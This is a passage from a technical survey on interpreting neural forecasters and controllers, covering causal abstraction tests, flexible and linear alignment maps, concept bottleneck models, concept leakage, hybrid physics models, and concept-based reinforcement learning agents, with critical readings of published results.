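Méloux and colleagues scored both a valid and a broken explanation 100 times and compared the two sets of scores. For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell the explanations apart almost every time. The gas needed more because its simulated measurements varied more. Someone with only one candidate explanation cannot make this comparison and may need more interventions to judge confidently whether it is valid.

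Rare faults take longer to find. If a fault shows on a fraction p of the sampled interventions, the chance that n of them all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Reducing this chance to 5% takes roughly 3/p interventions. The XOR fault shows in a quarter of cases if m, a and b are random, so 11 interventions are enough. A fault that shows in 1% of cases needs about 300.

Méloux and colleagues confirmed this pattern on transformers whose weights a compiler had calculated from a short program for ranking the numbers in a list. The broken explanation gave the first number the highest rank whenever that number was the smallest, which happens in one of every ℓ random lists of length ℓ. Detecting the fault took about 2.5ℓ interventions, and this number depended on how rare the fault was, not on the size of the transformer. An engineer who cares about a rare emergency should sample interventions that resemble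 it, because random ones may hardly ever reach it.

The high-level models in the benchmark are all deterministic. The software can handle high-level models that include randomness, but the reported results do not test this, although many forecasters predict probabilities for a range of outcomes. Only one of the ten systems is a neural network, and it was not trained. Méloux and colleagues also built every map from detailed to high-level variables by hand. CAE can score a proposed map but doesn't find one, so someone would have to find the map for a trained forecaster before using CAE.

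### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Networks seldom store each concept in its own units. In the earlier network that stores q and q + v, for example, velocity v depends on both latents, but the first also stores position q. Researchers therefore often transform a layer's activations h with an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, and look for the high-level variables in φ(h). To intervene, they swap part of φ(h) between two runs and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. Distributed alignment search trains φ so that these swaps produce the outputs a proposed algorithm predicts.

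Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this search can succeed for the wrong reasons. If φ may be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital images do.
- Different inputs always lead to different activations in every layer.
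- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare unit in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer for every input.

The proof turns the alignment map φ into a kind of lookup table. Since the activations identify the input, φ can give every latent a different number for each input, so that any single latent contains all the information about the input. Swapping latents between runs then creates combinations that no real input produces. φ⁻¹ is still undefined for these combinations, so it can be defined to map each one to a pattern of activations that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. There are always enough patterns, because uncountably many produce each output and the combinations are countable. The resulting alignment is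 perfect, even though φ contains the algorithm's steps and the network doesn't.

For example, in a model that forecasts a spring's motion, φ could support one algorithm that calculates with velocity and another that calculates with energy. The theorem does not strictly cover real-valued sensor readings because they are not countable, but digitised readings are.

In experiments, Sutter and colleagues found that the problem also occurs in cases that don't meet all the conditions. One small network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors with continuous values were both equal or both unequal. With flexible maps, IIA exceeded 80% even when the network's weights were random. IIA reached 100% on language models with random weights for a task that involves identifying who receives an object in a sentence. In both cases, the high IIA evidently came from φ. Aligning an untrained network is therefore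 as useful a control here as it is for probes.

Some results did depend on training. As the largest language model tested learned the task, simpler maps became sufficient, and linear maps tracked the model's performance more closely than flexible maps did. The flexible maps also failed when test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. For a forecaster, one could similarly fit φ on springs in one stiffness range and test it on springs in another.

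Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting the map φ to linear functions if there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant concepts linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to choose between a simple map with moderate accuracy and a complex one with high accuracy.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even a fixed pair of models can have more than one valid map. Swapping position and momentum in the frictionless spring discussed earlier gives a second map, unless the explanation must also reproduce the measured position. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) show that if each concept has its own block of latents, it is always harmless to rewrite the latents within a block in any invertible way and to reorder the latents, provided one keeps track of which latents belong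 to which concept. Any other change breaks at least one possible explanation. For example, suppose two yes-or-no concepts x₁ and x₂ each have a latent, and someone replaces the first latent with x₁ XOR x₂. To set x₁ to 0, a researcher must now copy the current value of x₂ into the first latent, so no single fixed value works.

### When linear maps mislead

Restricting φ to linear maps does not remove the problem either, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. A linear map can join a direction that merely distinguishes inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output. Suppose a traffic forecaster stores a car's colour c, which it never uses, and its speed s, which determines the forecast. A blue car has (c, s) = (−1, 0) and a red one has (1, 0), where 0 stands for average speed. Now swap their values along the direction v = (0.71, 0.71), halfway between colour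 and speed. The blue car's activations become

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

and its forecast speed rises. The swap makes it look as if the forecaster uses colour to predict speed.

The researchers found a similar effect in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. They looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one. A map only slightly more flexible than a rotation found two dimensions in which swaps changed the answer as a carry should, for example from 91 to 81. Removing both dimensions only lowered accuracy to 98.8%, so ordinary addition hardly depended on them, though the researchers acknowledge that the model might have compensated for the loss. The inputs also differed along one direction while the output changed along a perpendicular one, whereas the two directions could be lined up for a genuine grammatical feature.

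CAE's test of omitted variables would reveal the error in the colour example if the explanation were that colour alone determines the forecast, because changing the omitted direction, (−0.71, 0.71), would alter the forecast. The test is harder to apply to a single variable in a large network. In the addition task, the activations outside the supposed carry variable also contain the digits, so overwriting them would change the answer even if the carry variable were genuine. A researcher would first need an explanation that also accounts for the digits.

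## Forecasting models trained to use named concepts

To test a trained network causally, researchers need a map from its activations to human-defined variables. Such a map can be hard to find, and a very flexible one can fit almost any explanation. Developers can avoid the search by deciding before training which internal variable will stand for which concept. After training, they must check whether each variable still represents its assigned concept.

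### The concept bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave this approach its usual form. One network, g, predicts the concepts from the input, and a second, f, predicts the output from those concepts alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

In terms of probabilities, the model factorises as

P(y, c | x) = P(y | c) · P(c | x)

This assumes that once the concepts are known, the input adds no further information about the output.

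Suppose a machine monitor computes the risk of failure as 0.1 + 0.5·overheating + 0.3·stress. If g returns 1 for overheating and 0.4 for stress, the risk is 0.72. An engineer who finds that the machine is cool can set overheating to 0, which lowers the risk to 0.22. Koh and colleagues stress that such a correction changes only the model's value for the concept. It does not predict the effect of cooling a hot machine, because f may rely on non-causal correlations.

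They compared three ways to train the two networks:

- Independent: f learns from the true concept labels, and g separately learns to predict those labels.
- Sequential: g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- Joint: both networks learn together by minimising L_task + λ·L_concept.

Joint training with a very small λ produces an ordinary network whose bottleneck need not resemble the concepts, but it approaches sequential training as λ becomes very large.

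On about 36,000 knee X-rays, the models predicted the severity of arthritis through ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. The sequential and joint models had a root mean square error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. Replacing two predicted concepts with a radiologist's values reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was slightly less accurate than the others without corrections, but the most accurate when all ten concepts were corrected, because its f had trained on true concept values. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, the corrections slightly increased the error.

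Koh and colleagues also trained linear probes to find the same ten concepts in the ordinary network. The probes' average error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. This result favours building concepts into the model, at least when a developer has labels and knows which concepts matter.

### Concepts that drift during a forecast

A forecasting model also has to carry its concepts forward in time. De Felice and colleagues propose a loss with three parts:

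L = α·L_task + β·L_concept + γ·L_prop

L_task compares the forecast with what happened. L_concept compares the encoder's concepts with their labels at the current time, and L_prop does the same for the propagated concepts at later times.

Without L_prop, a concept can lose its meaning even if the encoder is perfect and the forecasts are accurate. Suppose the propagation stage shrinks the value for thermal stress by 2% too much at every step. After 50 steps the value is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, of what it should be. A decoder trained on 50-step forecasts can compensate by multiplying by 2.75, so L_task does not penalize the error. But if an engineer replaces the propagated value with the true stress, the decoder still multiplies by 2.75 and the forecast is far too high.

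Drift need not build up this steadily. Errors may fade in a system that settles back to equilibrium and grow in a chaotic one.

L_prop needs concept labels at future times, which take a lot of work to produce, so De Felice and colleagues suggest labelling only every nth step. The model would carry a corrected concept value forward, so one correction could serve for a whole forecast. They present the loss as a proposal for others to develop, and it checks concepts only as far ahead as the labels reach.

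### Pulling a transformer towards known signals

van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024), in *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers*, tried a looser kind of bottleneck on Autoformer, a transformer for long-range forecasts. They divided the middle of its three encoder layers into three components. Training pulled the first towards the forecasts of an autoregressive model, which predicts each value as a weighted sum of past values. It pulled the second towards the hour of the day and left the third free. They also removed the connection that normally lets information skip this part of the layer. In one version the components were attention heads, and in the other they were slices of the feed-forward block's output.

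The loss was

L = 0.7·(forecast error) + 0.3·(1 − average CKA)

where CKA, or centered kernel alignment, measures the similarity of two representations. It first computes how similar each pair of examples is within each representation, then compares the two sets of similarities. In its simplest form, H holds the component's activations and S the concept's values, with one row per example and every column centred on zero:

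CKA = ⟨HHᵀ, SSᵀ⟩ / (‖HHᵀ‖·‖SSᵀ‖)

The angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries.

Van Sprang and colleagues trained the models with five random seeds on each of six data sets. The mean squared errors were:

| | Attention bottleneck | Feed-forward bottleneck | No bottleneck | Autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.231 | 0.207 | 0.280 | 0.497 |
| Traffic | 0.642 | 0.393 | 0.619 | 0.420 |
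| Weather | 0.290 | 0.271 | 0.269 | 0.006 |
| Illness | 3.586 | 3.661 | 3.405 | 1.027 |
| Exchange rates | 0.195 | 0.155 | 0.152 | 0.082 |
| Electricity transformers | 0.177 | 0.174 | 0.155 | 0.034 |

They conclude that the bottleneck leaves performance largely unaffected. On the last four data sets, the feed-forward version raised the error by 1% to 12% and the attention version by 5% to 28%. The apparent improvements on electricity and traffic are doubtful. On electricity, the error of the model without a bottleneck varied greatly between seeds, and a similar model scored 0.202 in a second comparison. On traffic, the feed-forward version's figure of 0.393 and standard deviation of 0.013 exactly match the attention version's mean *absolute* error and its standard deviation, so someone probably copied the wrong entry. Without the free component, the feed-forward version scored 0.627.

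The autoregressive model beat every transformer on four data sets. On the weather data, its error was about 45 times lower. That gap is so large that the model may have had an easier task, such as forecasting one variable instead of 21. If the comparison is fair, a user who wants an understandable forecast could use the simple autoregressive model by itself.

A high CKA does not mean that any single unit matches a concept. If R is a rotation, replacing H with HR leaves the score unchanged, because

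(HR)(HR)ᵀ = HRRᵀHᵀ = HHᵀ

If the concepts are the temperatures T₁ and T₂ of the two connected tanks, a component whose two units store (T₁ + T₂)/√2 and (T₁ − T₂)/√2 has a CKA of 1 with them, although neither unit is the temperature of a tank. When the concept is a single number, a CKA of 1 does mean that every unit is a multiple of it. But a component with one unit equal to the concept and an unrelated unit of equal variance still scores 0.71. On the electricity data, the scores for the autoregressive model were about 0.6 in both versions, and the scores for the hour of the day were 0.99 in the attention version and 0.77 in the feed-forward version.

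Van Sprang and colleagues then tested whether they could correct the time component alone. They shifted the electricity model's timestamps by up to 23 hours, then replaced this component's activations with those produced by the correct timestamps. This improved the feed-forward version's forecasts for every shift, bringing the error close to its original level, but made the attention version's forecasts worse for small shifts. The attention version had a much higher CKA but was harder to correct, so this similarity score was a poor guide to whether the component could be used to control the model.

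The repair is useful mainly as a test of where the model uses the time, since anyone who knows the right timestamps can simply enter them. The feed-forward result suggests that most of the relevant information passes through the intended component. Repairing the free component instead would show how much of that information also passes through it.

### Concepts defined by rules

The hour of the day needs no annotator, but most concepts do. One way to avoid the cost is to define a concept by a rule that a computer can check. Van Sprang and colleagues describe an anomaly detector by Ferfoglia and colleagues (2024) whose concepts are formulas in signal temporal logic. This language adds operators such as "globally", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example,

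globally (T > 90 → eventually within 5 minutes T ≤ 90)

means that the temperature never stays above 90 degrees for more than five minutes. Such a formula has a fixed meaning and translates directly into words. It can also express duration and order, which a snapshot such as "hot" cannot.

In *ConceptTS*, Jiang, Chen and Liu (2026) gave a language model a description and summary statistics of air-quality data from Beijing. The model proposed concepts such as "is the sub-window cold?" and wrote a short program for each one to label the data. The forecaster learns to predict these labels for the past, for short stretches of the forecast period and for the whole period. It then forecasts fine-particle pollution (PM2.5) from the predicted concepts. When Jiang and colleagues raised the value of a concept for calm air, the forecast pollution rose on both a clean and a polluted day, as it should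 when no wind disperses the particles.

At one site the average error was 12.7 micrograms per cubic metre, about 3% higher than the best alternative's. But in this test the model received measurements of future weather and of future levels of other pollutants, which would not be available in a real forecast. With only past data, the error was 55.6. The rules are also limited as definitions, since they use summaries such as averages and slopes, and the concepts that depend on the shape of a curve, such as a steady rise, were the hardest to learn.

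D'Elia (2025), in *Interpretable Neural System Dynamics*, proposes to learn the relations between concepts as well. The method would extract the concepts from raw data, find a graph of which concepts cause which, and fit an equation for how each one changes. D'Elia, Termine and Flammini (2025), in *Towards explainable decision support using hybrid neural models for logistic terminal automation*, apply this plan to a freight terminal where trains run late whenever truck traffic is heavy. The trucks may cause the delays, or slow cranes may cause both the delays and the heavy traffic. With a correct graph, planners could use the model to estimate what an extra crane would change.

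Both papers describe a research programme and report no forecasting results. The steps also depend on each other, so if the variable labelled "crane idleness" partly tracks truck traffic, the second step may draw an arrow from cranes to delays when the trucks are the cause.

### Leakage

A concept's value can give the correct label and also encode other information. Suppose the machine monitor returns 0.90 for some overheating machines and 0.99 for others, so that both are correctly labeled "overheating" because their values exceed 0.5. Joint training may have led g to return 0.99 when the temperature is rising and 0.90 when it is falling, since this helps f forecast failures. If an engineer then confirms the overheating by setting the value to 1, f responds as if the temperature were rising.

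This is leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines one form of it with mutual information I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another:

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

In one form of leakage, the model's value Ĉ for a concept provides more information about the output Y than the true concept C does. For example, suppose half of a group of overheated machines are heating up, half are cooling down, and exactly the ones heating up will fail. The true label is "overheating" for every machine, so it provides 0 bits of information about failure. The model's value is 0.90 for one half and 0.99 for the other, which provides 1 bit, enough to predict every failure. In a second form, the model's value for one concept provides more information about another concept than the true label would.

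Researchers first demonstrated the problem on images. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives the example of predicting whether a digit is odd or even from the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", in a data set with no 4s or 5s. The correct answer for both concepts is always "no", but a model's graded outputs can still carry information about the digit. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data whose concepts were uninformative by design. A model with graded outputs classified the data well, but rounding the outputs to 0 or 1 reduced its accuracy to about 50%, no better than guessing.

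Rounding removes real information too, such as the model's uncertainty about a concept. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez traced part of the problem to named concepts that don't contain all the information the task requires. Training then leads the network to encode the missing information in the concepts' values. Forecasting models are especially prone to this, because a few yes-or-no concepts can hardly determine a temperature to the nearest degree.

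Later work offers several ways to measure leakage:

- Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the extra information directly. In their synthetic tests, the stability of the estimate depended on which classifier they used to compute it.
- *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) sorts the concepts from least to most correlated with the output and adds them one at a time. Leakage is the average amount by which the learned concepts predict the output better than the true ones do.
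- *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains the model with concept labels shuffled between examples. The shuffled labels contain no information about the input or output, so accuracy above chance indicates a leak. A second test replaces the model's concept values with the true ones and checks whether accuracy falls.

Another remedy is to fix the concepts before the model sees any output labels. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, 2026) does this for a classifier. The method cuts a series wherever it departs from a frozen forecaster's predictions, then sorts the pieces into 8 to 32 groups, which serve as concepts. Abeywickrama and colleagues correctly say that these concepts avoid leakage from a concept extractor that has learned from the labels. But the classifier receives graded memberships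 in every group, which can contain more information than the name of the nearest group. People also name the groups only afterwards, so nothing ensures that a group matches a concept anyone already uses.

### What a forecaster sends around its concepts

ConceptTS has two routes for extra information. The first is a deliberate bypass, a small channel that carries numerical detail straight from the encoder to the forecast. Jiang and colleagues varied the penalty on this channel and measured the average error with and without it:

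| Penalty on the bypass | Error of the full model | Error with concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.71 | 33.07 |
| 0.1 | 13.65 | 18.75 |
| 1.0 | 15.35 | 15.43 |

The most accurate version depends heavily on the bypass, so a user who reads only its concepts misses much of what determines the forecast. This version fails the condition in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) that the concepts should fully determine the output. With the strongest penalty, the concepts account for nearly all of the forecast, but the error is about 21% higher.

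The second route is the concept values themselves. With the bypass switched off, inverting every concept label raised the error from 15.4 to 99.7, so the forecast depends on the concepts. But replacing the model's values with the true yes-or-no labels also raised the error, to 23.3. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model's graded values express degrees, such as "very cold" and "slightly cold".

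If so, the leakage is fairly harmless, because a user would expect a higher value to mean colder air. It would be worse if the value for "cold" also tracked the wind. The researchers could tell these cases apart by checking whether the value still predicts wind speed among periods with the same temperature. Another possible explanation involves no leakage. The decoder learned from imperfect, graded predictions and had never received exact zeros and ones. Koh and colleagues found that such a mismatch can make corrections less effective.

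### A benchmark with known concepts

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial data to distinguish between these explanations. Its models classify pictures of fictional robots into two types, using body parts as concepts. The researchers wrote the rule that determines the type, so they know which concepts are relevant.

A standard bottleneck model trained on concept labels from an automatic labeller was 71.9% accurate. Accuracy fell to 53.6% when the researchers replaced all its concept values with the true ones, and it fell by a similar amount when they instead rounded the model's own values to 0 or 1. Rounding does not change any yes-or-no answer, so the model had relied on the graded part of its values, which rounding removes. In a model with the relevant concepts and correct training labels, replacing every concept value with the true one raised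 accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. The same rounding test on ConceptTS would show how much its forecast depends on the graded part of its concept values.

The benchmark also tests what happens when a concept is missing. The true rule depends on whether a robot's feet are pointed or flat, and the feet come in ten varieties. In one set-up, the models trained on six varieties, each as its own concept, and were tested on all ten. A robot with an unfamiliar foot therefore had "no" for every foot concept. Even after the researchers corrected every concept, the standard model was right for only 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the others.

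Concept embedding models might avoid this problem because they represent each concept with a list of numbers that can hold additional information, though *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that they may leak more for the same reason. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet recovered the foot shape from these numbers with 99% accuracy, but a probe trained only on familiar feet was between 30% and 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The information was present, but in a form that the part of the model trained on familiar feet could not decode. The model made little use of it, and even with perfect corrections it did not outperform an ordinary network. On its own, the probe trained on unfamiliar feet would have overstated what the model could do with those robots.

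A plausible constraint on a mechanism can also cause problems. Skirzyński and colleagues required the model to give knees a non-negative weight, although having knees counts against one robot type, and the weight became zero. Accuracy without corrections rose, because the model detected knees no better than chance and now ignored them. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only 1 to 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 before, so someone who checked only the uncorrected accuracy would have accepted the wrong constraint.

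These data are images rather than time series, so the exact figures will not carry over to forecasting, but the missing-concept problem probably will. An engineer who lists the known ways a machine can overheat may leave some out, just as someone who lists six kinds of feet may.

### Whether leakage is always harmful

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model restricted to them can be too inaccurate to be useful. On this view, leakage is benign if the model still responds properly to corrections, and developers can encourage this by training the model to perform well when all the concepts are set to their true values. In the monitoring example, f would learn to forecast from a value of exactly 1 for overheating and get the trend from elsewhere.

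That standard is reasonable for someone who wants an accurate forecast and the ability to correct it, but weaker for someone who wants to know why the model made the forecast. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concepts are incomplete, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This seems too strong. If a forecast depends only on a few rounded concepts and a readable rule, the concepts and the rule explain the forecast completely, even if they explain the weather poorly. A leaky model may predict the weather better, but its concepts no longer fully explain its forecast.

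### Wrong concepts, right answers

In a leaking model, the concept's label is right, but its value contains extra information. A model can also produce the right output from concepts that are wrong and contain no extra information. Researchers who combine neural networks with logical rules call this a reasoning shortcut.

Suppose an alarm sounds when exactly one of two valves is open. A developer builds this rule into a model and trains it on pressure readings and alarms, without labels for the valves. The network may learn to identify every open valve as closed and vice versa. It would still predict every alarm correctly, because reversing both valves' states doesn't change whether exactly one is open. The error appears only when someone inspects the concepts or reuses them under another rule, such as an alarm for two open valves.

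Neither rounding the concepts nor adding more data of the same kind solves the problem. Labels for one valve would be enough to solve it, because the rule and the alarm would then determine the state of the other. Tests for leakage would not detect the problem, because the inverted concepts contain exactly as much information about the alarm as the true ones.

### Physical equations with neural corrections

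Hybrid physics models have a similar weakness. They combine a known equation, whose parameters have a physical meaning, with a neural network that supplies whatever the equation leaves out. Take the damped spring with a mass of 1, a stiffness of 1 and a damping of 0.2. An engineer who knows about the spring but not the damping might fit

acceleration = −k·q + r(q, v)

where r is a neural network. The true acceleration is −q − 0.2v. But for any k at all, the correction

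r = (k − 1)·q − 0.2v

reproduces it exactly. With k = 5, the network cancels four fifths of the spring's force and the forecasts are still perfect. The parameter labelled "stiffness" then means nothing, because the neural part has absorbed what the physical part should explain. Known outside forces, which separated stiffness from mass in the ordinary spring model, do not help. They reveal the total force at each position and velocity but not how the model divides it.

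The usual solution is to penalise the neural part. APHYNITY (Yin, Le Guen et al., 2020) minimises the neural correction while still fitting the data, so that the equation explains as much as it can. Takeishi and Kalousis (2021) apply a related idea to generative models, penalising differences between the full model's output and that of the physical part alone. They also train the encoder on data simulated from the equation, for which the true parameters are known.

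The smallest correction is not always the true one, though it is usually a sensible choice. If someone releases the spring at q = 1 and records it until it stops, the mean square of r is smallest at k ≈ 0.96. As the oscillation dies away, friction is slightly correlated with position, so the spring term accounts for a small part of the friction. This 4% bias may be acceptable. But if the machine also contains a second, unknown spring with a stiffness of 0.5, the same penalty gives a k close to 1.5, because the spring term can fit the second spring's force as easily as the first's.

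A restriction based on knowledge of the system works better than a general preference for small corrections. If the engineer knows that only friction is missing, they can give the network only the velocity. The correction r(v) cannot represent a force that depends on position, so k = 1 is the only value that fits the recording.

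## Controllers: named concepts and learned summaries of the dynamics

A model that forecasts a spring's motion has to track both position q and velocity v, but a controller needs only the information that determines the best action. The earlier policy F = −2v, for example, depends on velocity alone. A network trained to imitate it does not need to represent position, so failing to find position with a probe is not evidence of a fault in the network.

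A controller also influences which data it sees. Known outside forces can separate a spring's mass m from its stiffness k and damping b, but not if the force always follows the same policy. Substituting F = −2v into the spring's equation gives

acceleration = −((2 + b)/m)·v − (k/m)·q

The motion determines only two ratios, which are not enough to determine three parameters. Under this policy, a spring with m = 1, b = 0.2 and k = 1 moves exactly like one with m = 2, b = 2.4 and k = 2. To tell them apart, the controller would have to apply a different force.

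### Acting through named concepts

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, added a concept bottleneck to such policies, so that the action depends only on the estimated concepts. The whole network trains jointly, with a reward term in place of Koh and colleagues' task loss:

L = L_reward + λ·L_concept

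The labels cost nothing, because the simulator knows where everything is.

Grupen used the bottleneck to test whether agents cooperate. In one cooking game, two agents make and deliver soup, and the kitchen has enough equipment for each to work alone. Grupen overwrote each agent's concepts about its teammate with a fixed value, such as zero. The reward fell sharply for some trained pairs but hardly changed for others, which suggests that the agents in those other pairs were working independently. If overwriting an agent's concepts about itself leaves the team's reward unchanged, that agent was contributing little.

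A fall in reward shows that the policy uses the concepts, but it is weaker evidence of cooperation, because an agent that watches its teammate only to avoid collisions would also do worse. Setting values to zero may also create situations that did not occur in training, as Grupen acknowledges. Copying the teammate's position from another moment of the game would keep the individual values realistic.

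### The wrong paddle

In many games the best action depends on how objects relate to one another. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore built agents called SCoBots. SCoBots extract objects and their properties, compute relations such as distance and speed with human-written functions, and choose an action with a decision tree. The researchers first train a small neural network as the policy, then distil it into the tree. Because the functions are fixed, "distance" keeps the same meaning throughout training.

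On nine Atari games, SCoBots scored at least as well as ordinary deep networks, and slightly better on five of them. The researchers helped SCoBots by reading the objects from the game's memory, removing concepts they considered irrelevant and adding rewards in some games. In Skiing, only the agents with extra rewards for approaching the flags reached human scores, while the others did worse than random play.

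The most informative result comes from Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. In one state the researchers examined, the tree chose its move from the vertical distance between the agent's own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so the heights of that paddle and the ball have a correlation above 0.99. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, both the SCoBots and the ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. Heat maps of the deep networks' attention had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which did not reveal that the networks would fail without seeing the opponent. SCoBots retrained without the opponent in their list of objects could play with the opponent visible or invisible.

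Every concept in the original Pong agent had the right name and value, but the policy used the concepts wrongly. De Felice and colleagues' separate condition on mechanisms should catch this kind of mismatch. Training could not correct it because following the ball or the opponent's paddle led to the same action in nearly every state the agent saw.

Removing the relations harmed the decision trees in six of the nine games but the neural versions in only one, probably because a network can compute distances without being given them. A readable policy may therefore need more named concepts than an opaque one.

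### Concepts inside a world model

Some controllers learn a world model and use it to train the policy. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) put a concept bottleneck inside such a model to help agents keep useful knowledge when their task changes. For example, a drone that has learned to follow cars may lose what it knows about roads when it retrains to follow other drones, and have to relearn it later.

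For each concept, the model computes two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". If it gives the concept a probability p, it passes on the mixture

p·e_present + (1 − p)·e_absent

No list of concepts covers everything that matters to a robot, so an additional vector, the residual, represents the rest. A training penalty pushes the residual to be perpendicular to the concept vectors.

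On recordings of robot manipulation, the model recognised concepts such as "grasped" with a mean accuracy of 91.9%. How good this is depends on how often each concept is present. If a mug is in the microwave in 5% of the images, always answering "no" is 95% accurate. The penalty also does not stop the residual from duplicating a concept. The lists (t, 0) and (0, t) are perpendicular for every t, but t can be read from either one. Switching off the residual, as Jiang and colleagues did with the bypass in their pollution forecaster, would show how much the predictions depend on it.

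### Choosing concepts that change the decision

Someone still has to decide which concepts to include. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) automate this choice for yes-or-no concepts. They call a concept decision-relevant if leaving it out would make the agent confuse states that require different actions.

Their method builds on the theory of state abstraction, which studies when an agent can safely treat different states as one. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by γ. The distance between two states is the largest difference over all actions:

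D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

The abstraction error ε is the largest distance between any two states that have the same values for all selected concepts. If V* is the value of the best possible policy and V_c the value of the best policy that sees only the concepts, then

V*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

Raman and colleagues give an example with four numbered places in a ring. The agent can stay or move either way, and it earns 1 for each step it begins at place 1 or 3 and nothing otherwise. The concept "even number" is enough for perfect play, because the agent should move from even places and stay at odd ones. The concept "divisible by three" groups place 1, where the agent should stay, with places 2 and 4, where it should move, so it doesn't allow perfect play. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the average total reward is 9.5 with the even-number concept and 9.1 with the divisible-by-three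 concept.

The same example shows how loose the bound is. For "even number", ε is 0 and the bound correctly guarantees no loss. For "divisible by three", ε is 1.9 and the bound allows a loss of up to 380, although the actual loss is at most 0.9 and no policy can earn more than 10 in total. The bound therefore barely constrains performance unless ε is very small.

The selection algorithm looks for k concepts that minimise the sum of the distances between states that remain indistinguishable. Raman and colleagues prove that one version, which must separate pairs of states strictly in order of distance, finds the set with the smallest possible ε. The proof does not cover the version they tested. They found the ordering rule too restrictive and instead required the concepts to separate at least 75% of the pairs with different best actions.

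They compared the algorithm with random selection and two simple rules on four games and a simulation of insulin dosing, each time selecting a quarter of the available concepts. When the agents received the true concept values, the algorithm did best in four of the five environments. Its lead over the next best method ranged from 5% in Boxing to 159% in CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart. In a grid world, it chose concepts for the direction the agent was facing, which the two simple rules did not choose.

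The exception was Pong, where the algorithm did poorly with true concept values but was among the best when a network estimated the concepts from images. Raman and colleagues suggest that the selected concepts make better use of uncertainty. Leakage could also explain the result, because the policy received the network's graded scores instead of rounded answers.

The algorithm's concepts also gave the highest reward after the researchers corrected half of the concept values. In CartPole, they led the alternatives by 40%. But correction raised the algorithm's reward by only 7%, so most of that lead probably existed before the correction.

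### Discovered concepts in a Go player

Without a list of candidate concepts, researchers can derive them from the trained network. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) sorted the activations of a program that plays Go on a 7 × 7 board into 64 clusters of similar positions. A second policy then learned to play using only the current position's cluster number.

To measure how much each cluster matters, Pravetz replaced the policy's moves with random legal ones whenever that cluster was active. Without these replacements, the policy won every game against GnuGo, a standard Go program.

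| Cluster | Share of positions | Win rate after ablation | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% | 9.4 |
| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% | 48.2 |
| C29 | 6.3% | 90.6% | 9.4 |
| C6 | 4.6% | 92.8% | 7.2 |

How often a concept is active is evidently a poor guide to how much the result depends on it. The ablation shows that random moves in positions where C16 is active hurt the result, but it doesn't show what C16 means. The win rates are also hard to interpret because it is possible to beat the opponent, GnuGo, on this board without distinguishing positions at all. Two policies that received the same cluster number in every position won 97% and 98% of their games.

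Pravetz also assigned positions to the wrong clusters, and the chosen move changed in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. This figure mainly measures how often different clusters lead to different moves. The paper presents it as evidence that the concepts cause the agent's behaviour, but the cluster number was bound to influence the move because it is the policy's only information about the position, apart from which moves are legal.

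When Pravetz repeated the clustering with other random seeds, the agreement between runs was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 means identical clusters. Another measure gave 0.59, which Pravetz takes as a sign of shared structure, but that measure does not correct for chance. The method failed on the video game Breakout, where the score fell from 15.1 points per life to 0.3, the same as random play. The right move depends on where the ball is heading, which the clusters did not capture.

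### From recent experience to a latent

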